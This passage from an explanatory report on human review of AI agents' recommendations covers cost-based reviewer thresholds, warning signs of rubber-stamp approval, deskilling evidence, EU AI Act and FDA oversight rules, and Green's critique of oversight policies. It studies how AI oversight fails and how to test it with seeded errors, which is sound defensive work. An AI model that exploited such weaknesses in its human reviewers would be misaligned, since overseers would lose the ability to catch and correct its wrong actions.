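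Comparing costs is a safer way to choose between them. Suppose 5% of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and each false rejection costs $100. B lets through 15 fewer errors than A but rejects about 238 more correct recommendations, which costs about $23,750. B is therefore the better reviewer only if a wrong action costs more than about $1,580.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also gives a formula for how much evidence a reviewer should require. In the notation used earlier for deciding when review pays, it is

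threshold = (1 − p) ÷ p × M ÷ L

If 5% of recommendations are wrong, a false rejection costs $100 and a wrong action costs $2,000, the threshold is (95/5) × ($100/$2,000) = 0.95. The reviewer should therefore reject when the evidence is at least about as likely to come from a wrong recommendation as from a right one. Under the assumptions behind d′, Reviewer A waits until it is nearly four times as likely. Reviewer A needs permission to reject more often, rather than training in how to spot errors. A reviewer with a low d′ needs that training or better evidence on the screen.

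### Signs that review is failing

Some warning signs appear in the ordinary logs, but detecting others requires seeded errors or a second review. Each may have a harmless cause, so it makes sense to investigate before changing anything.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Far fewer rejections than the agent's error rate | Approval has become the default | Send fewer routine cases, and ask for a judgement before showing the recommendation |
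| Complex cases take no longer than simple ones | Reviewers read only the summary | Put the decisive readings at the top of the screen |
| Nobody opens the underlying records, even for large payments | Checking takes too long | Quote the relevant line beside each claim |
| The catch rate falls late in a shift | Fatigue | Shorten sessions and rotate tasks |
| The queue keeps growing | More requests than reviewers can handle | Pause low-priority agents or add reviewers |
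| Reviewers catch seeded errors, but real ones surface later | The seeded errors are too easy | Base new ones on the errors that got through |
| Reviewers can no longer do the task without the agent | Loss of skill | Schedule regular work without it |

The organisation should also repeat the test whenever the agent changes, because a new model may make mistakes that the reviewers have never seen. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) similarly advises organisations to update their policies as the technology changes.

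Productivity targets can defeat a review that would otherwise work. Suppose approving a recommendation takes one minute, while rejecting one takes nine because the reviewer has to write a report and phone someone. A target of 40 cases an hour then leaves time for only two rejections. A reviewer who finds four errors must either miss the target or approve two recommendations they know are wrong. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing such targets and assigning the review to someone who doesn't benefit from approval. A minimum number of rejections would be no better, since a reviewer checking a good agent could meet it only by rejecting sound recommendations.

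### Loss of skill

Bainbridge predicted that people who only supervise a process would lose the ability to run it. Some recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to point out growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% afterwards.

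Loss of skill would produce this result, but the study was observational, and the later patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for. It also concerns spotting growths on a screen, so it can't show how quickly an engineer who approves restarts would forget how to diagnose a fault.

An organisation can test for the same problem directly by periodically measuring how many seeded faults reviewers catch unaided, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends. If that rate falls while their catch rate with the agent holds steady, the reviewers are relying on the agent for judgement they used to supply. Mitchell and colleagues, like Bainbridge, recommend regular unaided work, partly so that the organisation keeps some people who understand the task well enough to oversee it.

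### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Under paragraph 4(b), the supplier must provide the system in a way that enables overseers to remain aware that they may tend to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. The paragraph mentions in particular systems that give recommendations for human decisions. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system.

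These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set a date of 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. The change delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 14, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. For the uses listed in Annex III, the date is now 2 December 2027. The list includes software that filters job applications (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, 2026). For high-risk systems built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope.

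Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, and awareness alone is a weak safeguard. The Lahore physicians followed planted errors despite their training.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software for clinicians falls outside the US legal definition of a medical device, and so outside the FDA's rules for devices. According to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, one condition is that the software is meant to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when they diagnose or treat a patient. The current version of the FDA guidance dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued three weeks earlier, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

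The FDA doubts that clinicians can do such a review in a hurry. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that software intended for time-critical decisions may fail this condition, although the FDA has not defined "time-critical". According to the National Law Review, the agency will also consider how automated the software is. Software that fails the condition is still legal, but the FDA regulates it as a device. The condition concerns what the software is intended to let clinicians do, so a product could meet it even if busy clinicians never open the evidence.

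### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green compared what 41 policies ask of people with research on what people can do. He concluded that most people cannot perform the oversight the policies expect, and argued that such policies can do harm by giving false reassurance. A government can adopt a faulty algorithm because an official has the last word, and when the algorithm causes harm, the official is blamed instead of those who chose the system.

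The experiments with planted errors support the factual part of this argument for many review gates. A gate that catches 14% of errors does not make a dangerous agent safe, although the phrase "a human approves every action" implies that it does. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* similarly argues that if approvals are a formality, the agent is more autonomous than the policy says.

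It is reasonable to ask organisations to test oversight before they rely on it. Green similarly proposed that agencies show evidence that a form of oversight works before they use it to justify an algorithm. Testing helps where review can work, because it shows whether reviewers catch 80% of wrong recommendations, which is a real safeguard, or 14%, which is a reason to keep the agent from acting. It doesn't help where nobody can establish the right answer, or where the system would be unjust even if every recommendation were accurate.

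Testing could also become a formality if an organisation plants easy errors and announces a good score. To prevent this, it should decide before the test what catch rate it needs, based on the harm that wrong actions and false rejections would cause, and what it will do if reviewers fall short. Someone who doesn't depend on the agent's success should write the errors and publish the result. If reviewers still fall short after getting better evidence, more time and training, the organisation should restrict what the agent can do, even if a person approves every action.
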